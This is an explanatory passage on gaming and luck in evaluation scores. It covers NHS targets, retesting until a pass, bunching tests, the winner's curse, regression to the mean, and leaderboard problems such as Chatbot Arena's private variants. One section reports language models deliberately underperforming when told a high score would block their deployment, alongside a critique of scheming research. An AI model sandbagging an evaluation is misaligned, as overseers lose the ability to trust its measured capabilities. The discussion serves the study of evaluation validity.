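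Bevan and Hood put the share of organisations that gamed at 7% to 33% in the studies they cite. The lower figure matches the 3 of 41 trusts that misreported waiting lists, and the upper figure matches the third of ambulance trusts that corrected their times. These studies covered different targets and kinds of trust, so the range isn't an estimate for the whole service. Nobody audited the data systematically, even though much of it came from the trusts the government was rating. Evidence of gaming mostly surfaced through particular inquiries or by chance.

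The worst recorded harm occurred in work that had no target. A major hospital met its target for new eye appointments by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments. Over two years, 25 patients lost their vision as a result, and that is probably an undercount. Bevan and Hood call such neglect of unmeasured work *output distortion*. A separate study they cite found no relationship between hospitals' star ratings and the quality of their adult intensive care.

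### Reasons to stop at the line

Bevan and Hood take three effects from the history of Soviet production targets, including output distortion and the *threshold effect*, in which performance crowds towards the target. Those below the target try harder, while those above it can let their performance slip. English ambulance trusts aimed to meet the 75% target but not to exceed it. There were strong allegations that some moved depots from the countryside to towns, where crews can reach more people within 8 minutes. Rural patients would then have waited longer, and because crews would have kept reaching them too late to count towards the target, the trust could never have gone far above 75%.

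A *ratchet effect* occurs when this year's result sets next year's target. Soviet factory managers learned to exceed the plan only slightly. Suppose the company dropped its fixed cutpoint and required every agent to beat its own previous score by one point each month. If A's developers found a repair worth 6 points, releasing it all at once would raise A's score from 73 to 79, and A would need 80 the next month. Releasing it one point at a time would let A meet its target for six months, but customers would get the full improvement months later than they could have.

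A target based on past scores is also harder to meet for anyone who inherits an inflated score. Thomas and Uminsky describe American teachers who didn't cheat but risked dismissal because earlier cheating had raised their pupils' previous scores, so the pupils seemed to have got worse. A new team that stopped B from flattering customers could fail the company's monthly test for the same reason.

Basing targets on each organisation's past performance weakens the threshold effect and strengthens the ratchet effect, while a common target does the reverse. The company can choose which effect to accept, and it can reduce either one, for instance by giving some credit for points above the cutpoint. But a fixed cutpoint by itself gives A's developers no reason to raise its score beyond a safety margin above the cutpoint.

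### Retesting until a pass

A developer can also pass without changing the agent at all. Take an agent with a true score of 67, the same noise of 3 points and a cutpoint of 70. It needs an error of at least one standard deviation in its favour, which happens in 16% of tests. If p is the chance of passing one test, the chance of passing at least one of k independent tests is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

| Number of tests | Chance of at least one pass |
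|---|---|
| 1 | 16% |
| 2 | 29% |
| 3 | 40% |
| 5 | 58% |
| 10 | 82% |

An agent that should fail is more likely than not to pass if it gets five attempts. Its passing score then overstates its quality, a selection effect known as the winner's curse.

Repeated testing can let an agent pass by chance, even if nobody intends it. The company retrains every agent that scores between 55 and 70 and then scores it again. Even if the retraining changes nothing, the agent gets another chance to score above 70 through random variation. An agent with a true score of 67 is very unlikely to fall below 55 on any one test, so if one score above 70 is enough, the rule will nearly always end up keeping it.

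Repeated testing helps if the company averages the scores. Averaging five would shrink the noise to 3/√5, or about 1.3 points, and cut the agent's chance of passing from 58% to about 1%. An agent with a true score of 71.5, which deserves to pass, would pass 87% of the time on the average of five tests, compared with 69% on a single test. But the company has to fix the number of tests in advance, because a developer who can stop as soon as the running average reaches 70 still has an advantage.

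The calculation assumes that errors are independent from one test to the next. If every test uses the same customer questions, and those questions happen to suit the agent badly, repeating the test helps less. A language model can still answer the same question differently each time, so some of the error will differ between tests.

### Reading a pile-up of scores

All these responses can leave a trace in the distribution of scores. The number of ambulance calls should fall gradually with each extra minute of response time. Apart from some random variation, it did in trusts that had not corrected their records. In the other trusts, the count spiked at 8 minutes, which strongly implied that somebody had reclassified calls that took between 8 and 9 minutes. An excess of cases on the favourable side of a cutpoint is called *bunching*.

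The economist Justin McCrary proposed a standard test for it in 2008, originally to check whether researchers could fairly compare cases on either side of a line. It works like this:

1. Count the scores in narrow bands, none of which straddles the cutpoint.
2. Fit one smooth curve to the counts below the cutpoint and another to those above it.
3. Extend both curves to the cutpoint and take the logarithm of the ratio of their heights.
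4. Divide by the standard error to see whether the jump is larger than chance would produce.

A cruder version of the test compares only the number of agents in the two score bands on either side of the cutpoint. Suppose the cutpoint is 70, and a company with several hundred agents finds 30 with scores between 69 and 70 and 60 with scores between 70 and 71. The logarithm of 60/30 is 0.69, and its standard error is √(1/60 + 1/30), or 0.22, so the jump is about three standard errors and unlikely to be chance. With 3 agents in the lower band and 6 in the upper, the ratio is the same but the standard error is 0.71, so the jump could easily be chance. Four agents are far too few for any version of the test.

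A significant jump at the cutpoint may have a legitimate cause. B's developers might have fixed its handling of refunds and stopped at 70.5, which is a real improvement but still adds to the number of scores just above the cutpoint. A metric may also move in steps. If the company tests each agent on 20 conversations, task success can only change by 5 percentage points at a time, and composites will clump at certain values. These clumps should also appear away from the cutpoint, just as crews who rounded their times to whole minutes would produce spikes at 7 and 9 as well as at 8.

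Once the company has retired every agent below 55, the scores of its working agents stop abruptly at 55 because of those decisions. The test therefore needs the scores from before the decisions, including those from failed attempts. A gap in the scores just below 70 can also be misleading, because it may have occurred naturally and led the company to choose 70 as the cutpoint.

A smooth distribution also doesn't prove that nobody gamed the score. If every developer added 5 points through flattery, the whole distribution would shift upwards without a jump at the cutpoint. A trick worth 10 points would move a system from just below the cutpoint to well above it. The test is best at detecting small, targeted adjustments, like those in the ambulance records.

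Such a test for AI systems would need many scores judged against the same cutpoint. Public leaderboards rank models but usually have no pass mark, and developers often choose which results to publish. A certification body with a fixed standard would have more suitable data if it recorded every attempt. Thomas and Uminsky warn about AI metrics by analogy with the English cases, but they do not measure bunching in AI scores.

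### When a low score is the better one

Frontier laboratories' safety frameworks set capability thresholds for dangers such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. A model that crosses one needs stronger safeguards or may have to stay unreleased, so a developer in a hurry has an incentive to get a low score on these tests rather than a high one.

Developers can also use retests to get a model below a cutpoint. If a framework required safeguards at a score of 70 and a model's true score were 73, with the same noise, one test would put the model below 70 16% of the time, and the lowest of five would do so 58% of the time. A developer could also get a low score by testing carelessly, for example by giving the model poor tools or too few attempts, so a low score may only reflect a lack of effort in testing.

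Laboratories do not always interpret doubtful results in their own favour. In 2025, Anthropic applied its stricter safeguards against biological and chemical weapons to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, and OpenAI did the same with ChatGPT agent, although neither had established that its model had crossed the threshold. Treating a doubtful result as a crossing leaves a laboratory with much less to gain from a score slightly below the threshold, but the laboratory still decides which results are doubtful.

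A model could also hold its own score down. Some language models have scored lower on a test when researchers told them that a high score would block their deployment. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) discusses this result in a critique of research on *scheming*, in which an AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers do not want. The team, from the UK's AI Security Institute, compares the field with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes sign language. The ape researchers relied on striking anecdotes, and some unknowingly prompted the signs they hoped to see.

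One of the team's objections to a different experiment is that the models may simply have been following instructions. Researchers in that experiment had told or trained models to give wrong answers to questions about dangerous subjects, so obedience would fully explain the result. Obedience is a weaker explanation when the instructions only mention what a high score would lead to and leave the model to draw the conclusion.

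A more relevant objection applies to experiments that give a model two conflicting goals. Whether the result counts as scheming depends on how the model weighs the goals, and researchers usually offer no theory of how it does this. Summerfield and colleagues suggest testing the same conflict in a harmless scenario. A model told to recommend one dessert, and also told that another is better, might waver between them, and nobody would call that dangerous. A test about deployment could include a similar control, in which a high score only sends the results to a different folder. If the model's score fell just as much in the control, the threat of losing deployment would be a poor explanation for the drop.

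The deployment experiment compared scores with and without the warning, so it is stronger evidence than an anecdote. It shows that the warning made a difference but not why. The team also warns against reading a model's written reasoning as a direct record of its motives, even when the text mentions the need to underperform. They do not claim that scheming is impossible, and they want better experiments because they take the risk seriously. Their critique covers work published up to mid-2025, so it can't settle what newer models do.

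An evaluator who only needs a valid score does not need to settle all of this dispute. If a model's answers change when it learns what the score will decide, the score no longer measures its ability, whatever the reason for the change. But the remedy depends on the reason. If the model is responding to a cue in its instructions, removing the cue may be enough. If training has given it a lasting tendency to avoid certain outcomes, it might work out the stakes from other clues, and the evaluator would need to test it under conditions it cannot distinguish from ordinary use.

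## How much of a high score, or of a recovery after retraining, is luck?

An agent with a true score of 67 can pass a cutpoint of 70 by chance if its developers test it often enough. Similarly, if a company tests many agents once each, some will score above their true level by chance, so the top-ranked agent is probably lucky as well as good. Agents at the bottom have often scored below their true level by chance, and they tend to score better next time whether or not the company retrains them.

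Both effects follow from arithmetic, but the evidence on their size comes mainly from public leaderboards of language models, with one case from Chilean schools. The examples still assume a random error with a standard deviation of 3 points and, at first, that nobody games the score.

### The best of ten equal agents

Suppose ten agents all have a true quality of 70, and the company tests each of them once. Suppose also that each score is 70 plus an independent random error, drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3 points. The agent with the highest score is the one with the largest error, and the largest of ten errors is on average 1.54 standard deviations above zero. The winner's expected score is therefore 70 + 1.54 × 3 = 74.6, which overstates its true quality by 4.6 points. On its next test, it will score 70 on average.

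| Equal agents tested | Expected error of the top score, in standard deviations | In points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 4.6 |

This is the winner's curse, named after auctions in which the highest bidder has often overestimated what the item is worth. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, proved it for any choice between options with uncertain values. Someone who picks the option with the highest estimate should expect to be disappointed, even if each estimate is right on average. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof. Let V be an estimate and μ a true value, let "top" be the option with the highest estimate, and let "best" be the option that really is best. Then

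V(top) − μ(top) ≥ V(top) − μ(best) ≥ V(best) − μ(best)

The first step holds because no option has a higher true value than the best one, and the second because no option has a higher estimate than the top one. The last difference is zero on average, so the average overstatement of the top option can't be negative. The proof holds without a bell curve, equal options or independent errors.

The size of the overstatement does depend on those things. Smith and Winkler also simulated three options with evenly spaced true values. With a noise of 3 points, their results are:

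| True gap between neighbours | Expected overstatement of the winner | Chance that the best agent wins |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | 33% |
| 3 | 1.6 | 73% |
| 6 | 0.6 | 92% |
| 9 | 0.2 | 98% |

These overstatements come from a correction that Smith and Winkler (2007) published after a reader found an error in their simulation. The original paper's figures were much lower, with an overstatement of 0.7 points instead of 1.6 for a gap of 3.

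Errors that all the agents share don't add to the winner's curse. If all the agents answer the same unusually easy questions, their scores are all too high, but their order stays the same. If half of the error variance is shared, the top score among ten equally good agents is too high by 3.3 points relative to the others, instead of 4.6.

The statistician Andrew Gelman (2026) stresses in *The optimizer's curse* that picking the top scorer isn't itself a mistake. With ten equally good agents, the company loses nothing by doing so. The mistake is to rely on the winning score of 74.6, for example by retraining the winner when it scores 70 the next month. Gelman's own example involves many small choices. Suppose the company sends each of 20 types of question to whichever of two equally good agents scored higher on it. The winning scores are 1.7 points too high on average, and so is the company's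 forecast for the whole service. Adding more types of question doesn't reduce the error.

### How noisy are real scores?

A modest test would produce about 3 points of noise. Suppose agent B really solves 70% of its customers' problems, and the company checks 100 conversations. The measured rate then has a standard deviation of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 100), or 4.6 percentage points, which becomes 2.3 points of the composite at a weight of 0.5. If 40 customers rate B, and individual ratings have a standard deviation of 30 on the 0-to-100 scale, the average rating adds 1.4 points of noise. The combined noise is √(2.3² + 1.4²), or 2.7 points.

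Luck also affects school scores. Kane and Staiger (2002) note that the average American elementary school has only 68 pupils per grade, so a school's average score depends heavily on which children happen to be in the grade that year. One-off events, such as a dog barking in the playground on the day of the test, add more random variation.

With language models, the grading can also vary. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) reran the judge on the same answers in Arena-Hard, a benchmark on which one language model judges the answers of others. The total score moved by only about a point, but the outcome changed on 21.2% of the prompts. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, ran its judge ten times on each of 200 answers per task. The resulting uncertainty was small compared with the gap between the best and worst models, but about as large as the typical gap between neighbours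 in the ranking.

Rerunning the same test removes only part of the noise. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) separates the variance on a coding benchmark into variance from the choice of tasks and variance in a model's results when it repeats a task. Depending on the model, differences between tasks accounted for 59% to 95% of the variance. If the company's agents were similar, even unlimited reruns of the same conversations would only reduce 3 points of noise to between 2.3 and 2.9. Adding new conversations would reduce the noise from both sources.

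Operators can easily mistake repeated answers for independent ones. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) gives the example of a mathematics test with 30 questions, which Artificial Analysis ran ten times for its index. That produces 300 answers to only 30 questions. If a model gave the same answers in every run, the nine reruns would add no information, yet a significance test that treated all 300 answers as independent could make a trivial difference look conclusive.

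### Agents that recover without help

Now suppose the company has several hundred agents. Their true quality averages 70 with a standard deviation of 6, and the noise is still 3. The variance of the observed scores is 6² + 3² = 45, of which 36 comes from real differences. The share that comes from real differences is the *reliability* of the score, here 36/45 = 0.8. If both quality and noise follow bell curves,

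expected true quality = 70 + 0.8 × (score − 70)

An agent that scores 60 therefore has an expected true quality of 62. Its true quality could be 64 with 4 points of bad luck, or 56 with 4 points of good luck. Luck of that size is equally likely in either direction, but the fleet has about nine times as many agents near 64 as near 56, so bad luck is the more likely explanation.

If the company does nothing and tests the agent again, it will score 62 on average, a gain of 2 points. About 69% of agents that score 60 will do better on the second test. This is *regression to the mean*, and it also makes high scorers fall back. A retraining programme can easily take credit for it. Suppose the company retrains every agent that scores between 55 and 70, and the retraining has no effect at all:

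| Group | Average first score | Average second score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained (55 to 70) | 65.0 | 66.0 | +1.0 |
| Kept unchanged (70 or more) | 75.4 | 74.3 | −1.1 |

About 21% of the retrained agents would now score above 70. The programme's manager could truthfully report that a fifth of the failing agents had recovered and that the retrained group had narrowed the gap with the others by 2 points. The manager might also propose retraining the kept agents, since they seem to be getting worse. Even if retraining lowered every agent's true quality by half a point, the retrained group's average would still rise.

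Chile ran a similar programme for schools, the 900 Schools Program (P-900), which gave extra resources to those whose average test scores fell below a cutoff. Chay, McEwan and Urquiola (2003), in *The Central Role of Noise in Evaluating Interventions that Use Test Scores*, found that noise and regression to the mean had led conventional evaluations to greatly overstate its effect. They instead compared schools just below the cutoff, which got help, with schools just above it, which didn't but had probably had similar luck. By this comparison, the programme still had a significant effect, but a much smaller one than people widely believed. The company's retraining could likewise work and still get too much credit. Comparing the retrained systems with low scorers that were left alone would reveal this.

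Medical researchers face the same problem in studies without a control group, where they are likely to mistake regression to the mean for an effect of treatment. When the population's average is unknown, Ostermann, Willich and Lüdtke (2008), in *Regression toward the mean*, try a range of plausible averages and see for which ones an effect of treatment remains. The company could similarly try a range of fleet means. If its retrained agents rose from 65 to 67, luck would account for 0.2 × (fleet mean − 65) points of the gain. That would cover the full 2 points only if the fleet's true mean is 75 or higher, and half of them if the mean is 70.

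An agent's estimated quality also depends on which group's average it regresses towards. If D's 53.5 came from a single test, the formula puts its expected true quality at 56.8, above the retirement cutpoint of 55, and there would be roughly a 75% chance that the company was retiring an agent it had meant to retrain. But if D runs on an older model whose agents average 55, the estimate is 53.8 and retirement looks right. The company needs to choose the group before it sees which agents that choice would save or retire.

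A second test changes only the noise term, e, in the score equation. If B has learned to flatter customers, it will flatter them in the retest too, and the gaming will look like a stable part of its quality. A score can therefore be highly reliable, meaning repeatable, even when it has been gamed.

### One correction for both ends of the ranking

The formula that predicts the recovery of low scorers also corrects the scores of winners. If the company tests ten agents drawn from this fleet, the top score will average 80.3, which the formula lowers to 78.3. This overstatement of about 2 points is smaller than the 4.6 points for ten equal agents, because the winner's lead in that case was all luck, while most of the lead here is real.

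Smith and Winkler propose this kind of Bayesian adjustment, which they call "disciplined skepticism". It combines each estimate with what the decision-maker already knew about the options. The adjustment doesn't change the ranking if every agent has the same noise, but it can when some agents have had shorter tests. Suppose agent X scores 82 on a short test with a noise of 6, and agent Y scores 79 on a longer test with a noise of 3. X's reliability is 0.5, so its adjusted score is 76. Y's adjusted score is 77.2, so the company should prefer Y.

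A reliability of 0.8 meets the usual standard for research on groups, which is at least 0.70 or 0.80 according to *A standard for test reliability in group research*. But a score that meets this standard can still produce the spurious recoveries in the table above. Reliability also depends on how much the tested agents differ from one another. If several rounds of retirement reduced the standard deviation of the fleet's true scores from 6 to 3, the same test would have a reliability of 0.5, and an agent that scored 10 points below average would be expected to regain 5 of them without any retraining. A company that keeps removing its worst agents therefore has to test the rest more thoroughly each time to keep its decisions equally accurate.

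Ben-Haim objects that the Bayesian method requires somebody to supply the probability distributions. The company can estimate them fairly well for a large fleet with repeated tests. Estimating them would be much harder for a public leaderboard, whose models come from many developers and cluster near the top.

### Which records survive a correction?

Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimate the winner's curse from the leaderboard's own data, without assuming a bell curve. They need a table that shows how every model did on every task. Their main example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems on which their snapshot has results for 173 models. The correction for first place goes as follows:

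1. Draw 268 of the 500 tasks at random, allowing repeats, and rank the models on that sample.
2. Take the model that comes first in the sample, and subtract its score on all 500 tasks from its score in the sample. The difference is the sample's share of luck, because the full set stands in for the truth.
3. Do this 5,000 times and average the differences.
4. Multiply the average by √(268/500), or 0.73, because a smaller sample is noisier than the full test.
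5. Subtract the result from the real leader's score.

The samples have to be smaller than the full test because some of the small gaps on the real leaderboard are due to luck. In a full-sized sample, those gaps would be about as large as the new noise, and the method would count them as real differences. Smaller samples have more noise, so the accidental gaps matter less.

Two models shared first place on SWE-bench Verified with 79.2%, which the correction lowers to 78.3%. Their order relative to the third-place model is uncertain: in the same samples, the two leaders came first 30.5% and 29.0% of the time, and the third-place model 26.4%. Xu and colleagues put models whose plausible ranks overlap in the same tier. The top tier contains 13 models with 80% intervals and 29 with the stricter 99% intervals.

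The record on this leaderboard rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than the estimated inflation of 0.9 points. Xu and colleagues sensibly advise developers to claim a record only if their lead exceeds this estimate. The seven models may still have been better than their predecessors, though. Each earlier record was also the best of many scores, so it was probably inflated too, and some of the inflation cancels when one record is compared with the next. The 0.9 estimate is for the leaderboard as it stood in February 2026, and it varies with the settings. A separate check of the method gave 1.1 to 1.2 points.

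Xu and colleagues also tested the correction by choosing winners on half of each benchmark's tasks and scoring them on the other half. Over 14 benchmarks, the average error of the winning score fell from 2.38 to 0.73 points. In simulations with known true scores, the correction reduced the average upward bias from 1.41 to 0.21 points, but the typical error of a single winning score fell only from 1.97 to 1.55.

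The size of the problem varies a great deal between benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Models | Top score | Corrected | Models in the top tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tau2 Airline | 50 | 7 | 69.0 | 65.9 | 5 |
| LiveBench, instruction following | 50 | 81 | 86.8 | 82.9 | 19 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 173 | 79.2 | 78.3 | 13 |
| Tau2 Telecom | 114 | 7 | 98.3 | 98.1 | 1 |
| WildBench | 988 | 63 | 79.8 | 79.7 | 2 |

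Tau2 simulates customer service, so it is the closest of these to the company's own test. With 50 airline conversations and only seven candidates, luck accounted for about 3 points of the winner's score, and five of the seven could plausibly have been the best.

*The Leaderboard Lottery* measures how often the reported winner is the best model, using simulated data in which the best model is known. The data are modeled on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a ranking of openly available models. When the researchers drew new sets of prompts, the reported winner was the best model only 0% to 58% of the time. They also adapted an older statistical method, *multiple comparisons with the best*, which returns a set of models that contains the best one with 95% confidence. Those sets held 8 to 35 models. The method needs only each model's score on each prompt, which leaderboards already have.

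These percentages may matter less than they seem to for someone choosing a model. If ten models differ by a hundredth of a point, the reported winner will be the best only about 10% of the time, but it will always be almost as good as the best. The percentages matter more to a developer who advertises first place, or to a company that retires every agent except the top one.

### Variants that nobody reported

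Both methods assume that the table includes every candidate. If a developer privately tests 20 versions of a model and submits only the best, the calculation leaves out the other 19.

Outsiders can't know how many variants a developer tried, so Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, calculate how many it would take to make a published lead unconvincing. The top model on the first version of the Open LLM Leaderboard led by 2.61 standard errors. If the developer had no real advantage and tested one model, a lead that large would occur by chance 0.45% of the time. With *k* variants, the chance is at most *k* times as high, so it stays below the usual limit of 5% for up to 11 variants. The third-place model led the next by 1.81 standard errors, a lead that fails this test with three variants.

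That calculation makes no assumption about how alike the variants are. Variants of one model tend to get the same questions wrong, so each extra one adds less chance of a lucky high score than an unrelated model would. At the correlations that Yang and Chen measured in public families of models, their simplest estimate raises the limit for the top claim from 11 to between 13 and 17. When they allow for the possibility that selection also distorted their estimated inputs, the limit drops to 8 at a correlation of 0.56. They use 27 variants as a reference because *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports that one provider privately tested that many on another leaderboard. At typical correlations, 27 related variants provide as many chances for a lucky high score as 5 to 19 unrelated ones.

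The correlation is hard to estimate. In one family of five Qwen models, the variants' answers to individual questions correlated at about 0.90, but their overall scores, which averaged two tests equally, correlated at only 0.46. One test had 1,319 questions and the other 14,042, and the smaller test produced 91% of the noise in the average. This problem also affects the company, because the metric with the fewest observations in a composite score can supply most of the luck even if its weight is modest.

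The figure also depends on what counts as a new test. When Yang and Chen imagined drawing new subjects for the larger test, instead of new questions within the same subjects, the correlation of the overall scores rose from 0.46 to 0.92. Neuhof and Benjamini, in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, also found that rankings on that test vary substantially between subjects. If the company's customers ask about different things next month, its agents' ranks could change by more than this month's conversations suggest.

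For most claims that one model beats another, though, private variants hardly matter, because the lead is too small to be convincing even if each developer tested only one model. Yang and Chen checked 394 cases on the Open LLM Leaderboard in which a model ranked just above one from another provider. Only three of the leads passed an ordinary significance test that ignored private variants, and the median lead was 0.17 standard errors.

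A company that runs its own fleet has an advantage over these outsiders because it can log every variant its developers try. But Yang and Chen's guarantee applies only if the developers choose all the variants before they see any scores. If they look at the results, write a better version and test again, the number of variants no longer measures how much they searched.

### Searching with the test questions

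Many developers try different instructions for a model, then keep and refine the ones that score well, all on the same questions. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) call this *adaptive benchmarking* in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*. They argue that developers should report how well the whole procedure, meaning the search together with the version it picks, does on new questions.

Their method, SIREN, first freezes a shortlist of the candidates that the search produced. It then splits a fresh pool of questions into two parts ten times, each time using one part to set each candidate's weight and the other to score the result. Zhang and colleagues tested this with eleven open models on mathematics and law questions, using two search methods and four budgets. Reporting the best candidate's score on the full pool overstated the reference value by an average of 1.0 to 3.1 points, depending on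 the subject and the search method. SIREN's averages were within 0.2 points of the reference value.

Much of that difference probably isn't luck. The reference value is based on SIREN's own weighting, which favours better candidates only slightly. Two sets of instructions that get 40% and 30% of the questions right receive weights of about 52% and 48%. The reference is therefore close to the average of the shortlist, while a developer would deploy the best candidate. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the gaps for other methods include such differences in what each method measures.

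Another method in their comparison gives a fairer idea of the luck involved. It picks the best candidate on half of the questions and scores it on the other half, again over ten splits. In all four combinations of subject and search method, its average was 0.7 to 0.9 points lower than the best candidate's score on the full pool. That gap is smaller than the headline figures but still enough to change some decisions. With its default instructions, a Mistral model got 16.9% of the mathematics questions right. The best instructions from the longest search seemed to raise this to 17.6%, but the figure was 16.7% when choosing and scoring used different questions, so the search probably produced no improvement.

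### When luck is a minor problem

Large tests, wide gaps between candidates and short lists of candidates reduce the role of luck, but at different rates. Noise shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so halving the winner's curse takes four times as many tasks. If the company compared ten equally good agents that each succeed in 70% of conversations, it would need about 5,000 conversations per agent to keep the top agent's measured success rate within 1 point of its true rate on average, or about 1,250 to keep it within 2 points. If the agents tend to fail on the same conversations, with a correlation of 0.5, the company could measure the winner's advantage over the others just as accurately with half as many conversations.

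Testing 10 equal agents instead of 100 removes less than half of the expected overstatement in the top score, lowering it from about 7.5 points to 4.6. A wide gap between the leader and the rest reduces the overstatement most. On Tau2 Telecom, the leader was far enough ahead that 114 tasks were enough to establish first place, and its score needed a correction of only 0.2 points. Agent A's lead of 4.5 points over B in the original fleet of four is not that wide. The difference between two scores has a standard deviation of 3 × √2, or 4.2 points, so chance could easily give one of two equally good agents a lead of that size.

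Averaging over many agents also reduces the effect of luck. If the company tests the same 100 agents in two successive months, the noise in the fleet's average is only about 0.3 points each time, provided the agents' errors are independent. A rise of 2 points would then be far too large to attribute to chance, though gaming or easier questions could still explain it.

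## What did one public score do to the models it ranked?

Chatbot Arena is a website where anyone can compare the answers of two AI models and vote for the better one. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, started it in 2023, and its ranking soon strongly influenced developers and the press. The site also showed models more often if they had high ratings, and it stopped showing many older and weaker ones. Developers could still sell the removed models elsewhere, so removal was a smaller loss than retirement would be for the company's agent D.

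The Arena's rating measures which answers users prefer, rather than combining separate metrics such as cost and accuracy into a weighted composite. Most of the evidence on its effects comes from one audit, led by employees of a company that competes on the Arena, and from the organisers' reply.

### From votes to a rating

A user types a question, reads answers from two models whose names the site hides, and picks one or declares a tie. The organisers call this a battle. A plain win rate would flatter a model that met weak opponents, so they use the *Bradley-Terry model*, a statistical method from 1952 that is also common in sport. It gives each model i a strength πᵢ, and the chance that i beats j is

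P(i beats j) = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ)

The organisers find the strengths that best explain all the votes and convert them to points, with rating = 1000 + 400 × log₁₀ π. Only the difference between two ratings matters for the prediction:

| Lead in points | Expected share of wins |
|---|---|
| 17 | 52% |
| 38 | 55% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 400 | 91% |

Two models' ratings can be compared even if the models never faced each other in a battle. If A beats B twice as often as it loses, and B does the same against C, the rating method predicts that A will win four out of five battles against C. This works only if the battles involve similar questions.

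The mix of questions users ask determines how much each kind counts toward a model's score, because nobody sets the weights. Between April 2023 and January 2025, the share of questions in languages other than English rose from 23.9% to 43.5%. A model that was unusually good at Russian could therefore have gained points without changing.

### Twenty-seven private variants

Developers could test unreleased models on the Arena under code names. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, the 2025 audit, examined this practice in a study of 2 million battles, 243 models and 42 developers. Its lead authors work at Cohere, whose models compete on the Arena. They began the study after noticing that the site showed one of Cohere's models less often than its rivals, and they disclose this in the paper.

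The organisers' public data leave out private tests, so the researchers collected 5,864 battles between January and March 2025 and asked the models to identify themselves. This should barely have affected the ranking, because the Arena discards votes from battles in which a model reveals its identity. The researchers attributed 10 private models on the main leaderboard to Google, 7 to Amazon and 27 to Meta, which was about to release its Llama 4 models.

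A model's answer about its own identity is imperfect evidence. Two of the 27 models answered the question only once, and some of the organisers' own test systems identified themselves as ChatGPT. But the method probably missed models too, since it found six from Cohere while the organisers counted nine, though over a period about a month longer.

A developer with 27 private scores could release the highest-scoring variant and leave the other scores unpublished. Part of that variant's lead would be luck, as with any best-of-N choice.

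### How many points did private testing add?

The researchers tried it on the real Arena with Cohere's Aya Vision models:

| Submitted models | Ratings | Gap | Other models in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two identical copies of the 8-billion-parameter model | 1052 and 1069 | 17 | 4 |
| Two versions of the 32-billion-parameter model | 1059 and 1097 | 38 | 9 |

Each copy's rating had a margin of error of about 20 points, so their intervals overlap and chance easily explains the gap. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* treats the overlap as an answer to the criticism. It is only a partial answer, because a developer who could keep the higher-rated copy would have gained four places without a better model. The intervals of the two 32-billion-parameter versions also overlap, but the gap between their ratings is wide enough that some of it is probably real.

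The paper also simulates larger numbers of variants, but its figures are inconsistent. The main text puts the gain from testing 20 variants at about 50 points, while a summary box gives about 100 points for only 10. The larger figure seems to be left over from an earlier simulation that the organisers criticised in *Feedback on Figure 7*. That simulation drew ratings from a bell curve, and the width the researchers chose for the curve determined the result. The revised version simulates battles and fits ratings to them, so 50 points is the better figure, although it still depends on how much the variants are assumed to differ.

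An appendix to the paper separates luck from real differences. With n votes between evenly matched models, a rating has a standard error of about 347/√n, or 6.3 points after 3,000 votes. The paper estimates that the highest-scoring of 50 identical variants would score 17.7 points too high by luck alone. It uses an approximation that gives too high a figure for 50 variants, and the exact value is 14.3. The organisers' own simulation gave about 11, only a few points lower.

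The researchers and the organisers disagree more about variants that really differ. Suppose the true ratings of 50 variants have a standard deviation of 20 points, as in one of the paper's examples. Picking the top scorer then raises the expected rating by about 47 points (56 by the paper's approximation). About 43 of those points arise because Arena users really do like that variant more, and 4 are luck. The researchers count the whole gain as bias. The organisers reply that helping developers find their best model is one purpose of a benchmark.

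The organisers have the better argument if the reader is choosing a model to use, provided the developer releases the variant that won. But the ranking is misleading for comparing developers if one developer's best of 27 attempts appears next to another's only attempt, so access to private testing matters even when luck plays little part. The organisers say any developer could test as many variants as capacity allowed, but the researchers saw no private models from academic laboratories.

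The part of the released model's score that came from luck shrinks as the model collects new votes, but any real difference between variants remains. If the old votes stay in the calculation, an equal number of new ones halves the error from luck.

### Llama 4 Maverick

In early April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place on the Arena. Users were confused because they found it no better than models ranked below it. *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta* cites TechCrunch's explanation at the time that the version on the Arena was "optimized for conversationality" and differed from the one users could get.

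The organisers published more than 2,000 of the model's battles and added its public version to the site. In a statement that Willison (2025) quotes, they said Meta should have made clearer that it had customised the model for human preference, and that Meta's reading of the rules "did not match what we expect from model providers". They promised to tighten the rules.

Private testing can at least help a developer release a better model. In Maverick's case, the model that earned the high rating was not the one the public got, so users gained nothing from it. This fits the definition of gaming more clearly than anything else in the Arena's record.

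Surge AI, which sells data for training and testing models, blames the voters. When a user asked the customised Maverick for the time, it replied with several bulleted options, bold text and emojis but did not answer. Surge also reviewed 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. It has a commercial interest in showing that volunteers vote badly, and two careful readers can prefer different answers. But its examples include votes for a false answer over a correct one, and those votes count the same as any others in a preference rating.

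### Training on the Arena's questions

The Arena also gave developers training data. A developer that runs its own model receives every question users ask it on the site. The researchers estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the Arena's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, whose learned parameters anyone can download, received 29.7% combined. Private variants brought developers more questions.

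Last month's questions are useful because many are asked again. Of the questions Cohere received through the Arena in December 2024, 7.3% reappeared word for word in January.

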